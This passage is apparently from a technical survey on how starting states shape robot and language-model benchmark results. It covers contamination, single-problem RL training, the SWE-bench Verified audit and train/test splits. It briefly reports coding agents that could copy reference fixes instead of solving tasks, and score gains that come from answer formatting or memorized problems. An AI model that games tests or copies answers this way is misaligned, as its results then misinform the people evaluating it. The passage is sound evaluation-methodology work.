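In Zhou and colleagues' notation, moving the bowl changes only the initial arrangement, R₀, while the instruction and the rule for success stay the same. The reply is much stronger for their other kind of change, which gives the robot a different goal. Phuong and colleagues report that Fast-WAM completed 96.55% of episodes on the four suites it had trained on and 15.56% on LIBERO-90, whose tasks it had not seen. If a test mixes new goals with new positions, we can't tell from the score which one a policy can't handle.

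However, the starting states in deployment, not the notation, determine what a policy should be able to do. LIBERO's narrow test would suit the factory fixture described earlier, but a household robot has to find a bowl wherever someone left it. The instruction "pick up the bowl" doesn't specify a position, and people who cite LIBERO scores as evidence of progress towards general-purpose robots are making a claim about the household case.

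A policy fine-tuned on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations can succeed from starting states missing from those demonstrations. π₀.₅ with a visual memory, fine-tuned this way, succeeded in 67.4% of episodes with moved objects on the Object suite. It had also learned from many other robot recordings beforehand, so the LIBERO demonstrations may not have been enough by themselves. Missing demonstrations are an even weaker explanation for failures with changed arm poses, because the objects are in their usual places. ΔWAM's success rate of 96.2% shows that the task is still possible from almost all of the new poses, so impossible starts can't explain π₀'s rate of 6.6%.

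The more serious difficulty is interpreting a failure. Li and colleagues point out that if the objects in a LIBERO-based test stay put, a policy can succeed by memorizing their positions. If the objects move, a failure could mean that the policy couldn't find the object or that it ignored the instruction. Zero successes with moved objects therefore show that the policy has a problem but don't identify the cause. The test is also harsher when another object takes the target's old place than when the target moves a short distance into empty space, because in the first case a policy that relies on remembered positions picks up the wrong object every time.

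Spreading objects more widely in training does not necessarily make a policy follow instructions. RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, scatters the blocks in some of its training tasks over an area of 56 by 13 centimetres, so a policy has to look for them. Li and colleagues gave policies trained on these tasks the instruction "Pick up the blue block." Five of the six policies that passed the researchers' checks never moved the blue block first in 100 runs. They nearly always began with the red block, as the recorded demonstrations always had. Each training task had only one goal, so the policies never needed the instruction to decide which block to move.

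Results in *ΔWAM* are mixed on how much the wider spread helps with new layouts. When the layout changed, ΔWAM lost only 0.9 points on RoboTwin, compared with almost 40 on LIBERO, and Fast-WAM lost 8 points compared with 37. But π₀.₅ lost more on RoboTwin, about 22 points compared with 11 on LIBERO. The two benchmarks may not change layouts by the same amount, so the comparison can only suggest that the range of positions in training matters.

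A fair test of a household robot would move the objects over the range found in real homes, keep the goal the same, and report success for each distance the objects were moved, in centimetres. It would also record which object the arm touched first, as Li and colleagues did, to distinguish reaching for the wrong object from fumbling the right one. A separate test could change the goal while keeping the objects in their usual places. Developers who claim only that their policy works in a fixed layout can still quote the standard score if they also state that the objects moved by no more than a few centimetres.

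## Prompts and task snapshots as initial states for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Here the prompt is the initial state. Training and test prompts often come from the same source, as a robot's starting positions do. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so a test prompt can match or resemble some of that text even if it was never used as a prompt during reinforcement learning.

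### What an episode begins with

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens. While it works on a mathematics problem, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token. When the model finishes, a program compares its answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The initial-state distribution μ is the distribution of prompts.

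Some language models act as agents that run commands, edit files or click through websites. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode for such an agent as an instruction followed by alternating actions and observations. The agent's observations depend on the files and tools it starts with, so these are also part of the initial state. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, each episode starts with a report and a snapshot of the project's files from before the fix. The agent doesn't see the tests that grade its work.

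If the agent can find the programmer's fix in the project's history or on the internet, it can copy the fix instead of working it out. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) trains on tasks of this kind and therefore restricts access to reference fixes and hidden tests during both training and evaluation.

### What pretraining changes

As in the earlier experiments, the success rate depends on which prompts the evaluator chooses, and results on held-out prompts from the training source are weak evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of prompt. The model also learns nothing from a prompt it always or never solves if it is trained with the method that compares a group of attempts from the same start.

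The main difference is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from huge collections of web pages, books and code. A cart-pole network that begins with random weights hasn't been trained on any pole angle, whereas a language model may already have been trained on a test problem and its solution. An outside evaluator usually can't search the pretraining text to find out.

Evaluators also have no natural measure of how far a test prompt is from the training prompts. In a pole-balancing task, they can measure the distance by the pole's starting angle, but changing one number in a written problem may leave the solution method the same or make the problem unsolvable.

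### Training on a single problem

A pretrained model sometimes needs very few starting states in training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on one problem at a time. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model answer each copy eight times. One of the most effective problems was a geometry question about a circle through three points. The table gives success rates in per cent, including on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems.

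| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The circle problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 1,209 problems, including that one | 73.6 | 35.9 |

At most one of the 500 test problems could have been the training problem, so overlap between training and test starts can't explain a gain of almost 38 points. In the Thrower experiment, by contrast, an agent trained on one seed scored far worse on new seeds than agents trained on five. The language model started with much more relevant ability than the Thrower agents. Before this training, it already answered the circle problem correctly in 21.9% of 128 attempts.

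The training score was a poor guide to progress. Success on the circle problem neared 100% within 100 steps, but the average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When trained on a different problem, about wind on a sail, the model eventually mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish in its answers to that problem, but it still solved 74% of MATH-500 in readable text.

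Much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. The checking program looks for the result in a box, which the untrained model produced in only about 60% of its MATH-500 responses. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of format by rewarding any answer the program could read, right or wrong. With the sail problem, this raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, while rewarding only correct answers raised it to 72.8%. Rewarding format alone thus produced a gain of about 29 points, compared with 37 for rewarding correct answers.

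When a second language model judged the responses without requiring a box, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as before, so it wasn't simply writing correct answers outside the box. Many responses ended in repeated text, which may have kept the model from reaching an answer.

A change in format can also produce an apparent gain even if the answers stay the same. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a gain of 30.6 points from reinforcement learning on 500 multiple-choice questions, as measured by a checking program that reads only boxed answers. Part of such a gain can come from the model boxing more of its answers.

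Single-problem training helped much less with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family. Its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems. Wang and colleagues reported the saved version of each model with the highest average on the six benchmarks, so the scores are probably slightly too high, though this matters less for comparisons between training sets.

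### Problems the model had seen before

A model can also do well on a benchmark because of *contamination*, meaning that its training data included the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by showing models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model reproduced the rest exactly.

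| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60 | 3.80 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Minerva Math | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. A model is unlikely to answer so many incomplete questions correctly unless its training data included them.

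Earlier work had found that rewarding Qwen models at random could improve their mathematics scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, then tried random rewards on problems that could not have been in any model's training data. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300 others, with five-step expressions in one experiment and ten-step expressions in another.

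Few answers would match a long decimal exactly, so close answers earned partial credit. If the correct answer is 10, for example, 10.1 earns about 0.945. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

The fixed text around a problem can also distort results. Developers often wrap each problem in a chat template, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much worse on MATH-500 with the template than without it. Reinforcement learning mostly raised its score to the level it had reached without the template before this training. The template is part of every initial state in the test, so an evaluator should try several templates before crediting training with the gain.

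### What this means for the single-problem result

*Reasoning or Memorization?* makes MATH-500 results weak evidence that Qwen models learned to reason better, because training could have helped them produce answers they had already memorized. It doesn't refute the single-problem experiment, since it doesn't repeat that experiment on new problems.

Minerva Math provides a rough check on whether the gain depends on memorization, since the larger Qwen model could complete almost none of its problems. Training on the sail problem raised the smaller model's Minerva Math score from 8.1% to 29.8%, while rewarding any readable answer instead raised it to 22.1%. So the gain also appeared on a benchmark without clear signs of memorization, although most of it could again have come from better formatting. The remaining 7.7 points have a standard error of about 3.7 if we treat the two results on the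 272 problems as independent.

However, a low completion rate doesn't prove that a problem is new to the model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that partial-prompt tests can miss problems that appeared in the training data in different words.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mirage or Method?*, where they repeated single-problem training on logic puzzles. On the Operation set, neither model they tested could complete any of the truncated puzzles. Training on one problem still raised Qwen2.5-7B's success on this set from 27.2% to between 60.4% and 69.2%, depending on the problem. Training on the full set raised it to 82.4%. On SynLogic, a much harder set for this model, success went from 1.5% to at most 2.4% with one problem and to 42.6% with the full set.

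Their explanation is that one problem can bring out an ability the model already has but rarely creates a new one. They measure existing ability by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. In another experiment, training on one puzzle improved performance on puzzles of the same type but not on puzzles of other types.

The two studies disagree about why random rewards sometimes work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the effect to contamination and rejects mathematical ability as the cause, because the effect disappeared on RandomCalculation. But the RandomCalculation problems were both new to the model and very hard for it, so the results can't separate the two explanations. In *Mirage or Method?*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's success on Operation from 27.2% to 53.6% without any sign of contamination. This suggests memorization isn't necessary for the effect, though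 it may still explain much of the effect on MATH-500.

### Seen problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers checked for errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, found two separate problems with the benchmark, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

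The first problem is faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the bug report, and others checked for features that weren't requested. These faults are unrelated to shared starts, because they can cause a correct solution to be rejected even if the model has never seen the project.

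The second problem does concern shared starts, because the tasks come from public projects whose code many developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash Preview did this when given little more than the task's identification number.

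The audit doesn't estimate how many points this added to the models' scores. It also can't show whether a model read a task during pretraining or practised on it during reinforcement learning, but in both cases the model had already seen the starting state used in the test.

Faulty tests can make memorization more valuable. One task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that the parameter appeared around that version. A stronger programmer without this knowledge could fail the same task. Repairing the tests would remove this advantage, but the tasks would still be familiar to the model.

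### Training in one environment and testing in another

An agent can also become used to a particular website, game or code repository. Xi and colleagues trained language models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score in percentage points.

| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
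|---|---|---|
| WebShop, a simulated shop | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | +21.79 | −3.23 |

Testing within one environment would have made the training look much more effective. After training only on easier WebShop tasks, the same model's success on harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training in BabyAI, however, lowered its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. The new environments also differ in the actions they allow and how they present information, so an agent may have learned something useful about planning even if its gain is small.

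An environment's appearance is a poor guide to how well training in it will transfer to another. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, helped more in a simulated science laboratory than training in the more realistic ALFWorld did. The paper also recommends slightly randomizing the states an agent sees in training.

### Choosing how to split the prompts

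A developer can keep training and test prompts apart in several ways, but each leaves some possible leaks. With any of them, the model may still have learned the test material in pretraining unless that material is new.

| Split by | What stays on one side | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Each individual problem | The same problem in other words or with other numbers |
| Template | All problems built from one pattern | Methods that several patterns share |
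| Source | A whole contest, textbook or collection | Problems that one source copied from another |
| Date | Problems from before or after a cut-off | New versions of old problems |
| Environment | A whole repository, website or game | Code and conventions that environments share |

Splitting by prompt requires at least a search for duplicates. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared the first 120 characters of test problems, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, with several public training sets. One set contained 89% of the problems the paper had considered from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. *MHRC-Bench* (2026) compares digital fingerprints of whole code examples, which finds exact copies but can miss a copy with a renamed variable.

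A problem generator can produce the same problems for training and testing even when the random seeds differ. If a template adds two single-digit numbers, there are only 100 possible problems, so 700 random training problems will almost certainly include any given test problem. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) uses separate seeds for visible and hidden examples, then removes hidden inputs that also appear among the visible ones. Even without duplicates, a test from the same generator covers only one kind of problem. For example, RandomCalculation can show that a model improved at long arithmetic, but not that it improved at geometry.

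Developers can split tasks by source, training on tasks written for the purpose and testing on an existing benchmark. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trains on 1,700 such tasks. Of these, 1,000 require new changes to real repositories, so the request is new even if the model has already trained on the code. These 1,000 tasks also follow SWE-bench's format, so a gain on SWE-bench could partly reflect practice with that format.

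Splitting by date works best when the test problems appeared after the model's last training data, including data from any later updates. The Qwen results for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 show how much a one-year difference can matter. *AuraForge* (2026), which trains coding agents on security flaws, uses both environment and date to split its data. It assigns whole repositories to either training or testing and favours recent flaws for the test set, so 69 of the 82 test cases date from 2026. The training set also contains cases from 2026, so the split is not strictly by date.

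Coding studies differ in how strictly they separate training and test environments. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026) divides bug reports at random within each repository, so an agent can learn a project's conventions in training and use them in the test. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) also splits a single repository, but keeps related classes together so that inherited code can't leak between training and test. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) separates them more strictly, training on tasks from 30 repositories and running its main test on 48 tasks from four others. However, four repositories are a small sample. If each contributed 12 tasks and outcomes within a repository had a correlation of 0.2, the 48 tasks would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones.

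The best way to split training and test tasks depends on where the agent will work. A company that wants an agent for its own repository can train on older bug reports and test on newer ones, because the agent will still be able to use what it learned about that repository after deployment. A company that sells the agent to new customers needs to test it on repositories that contributed nothing to training, preferably private ones that the model can't have read.
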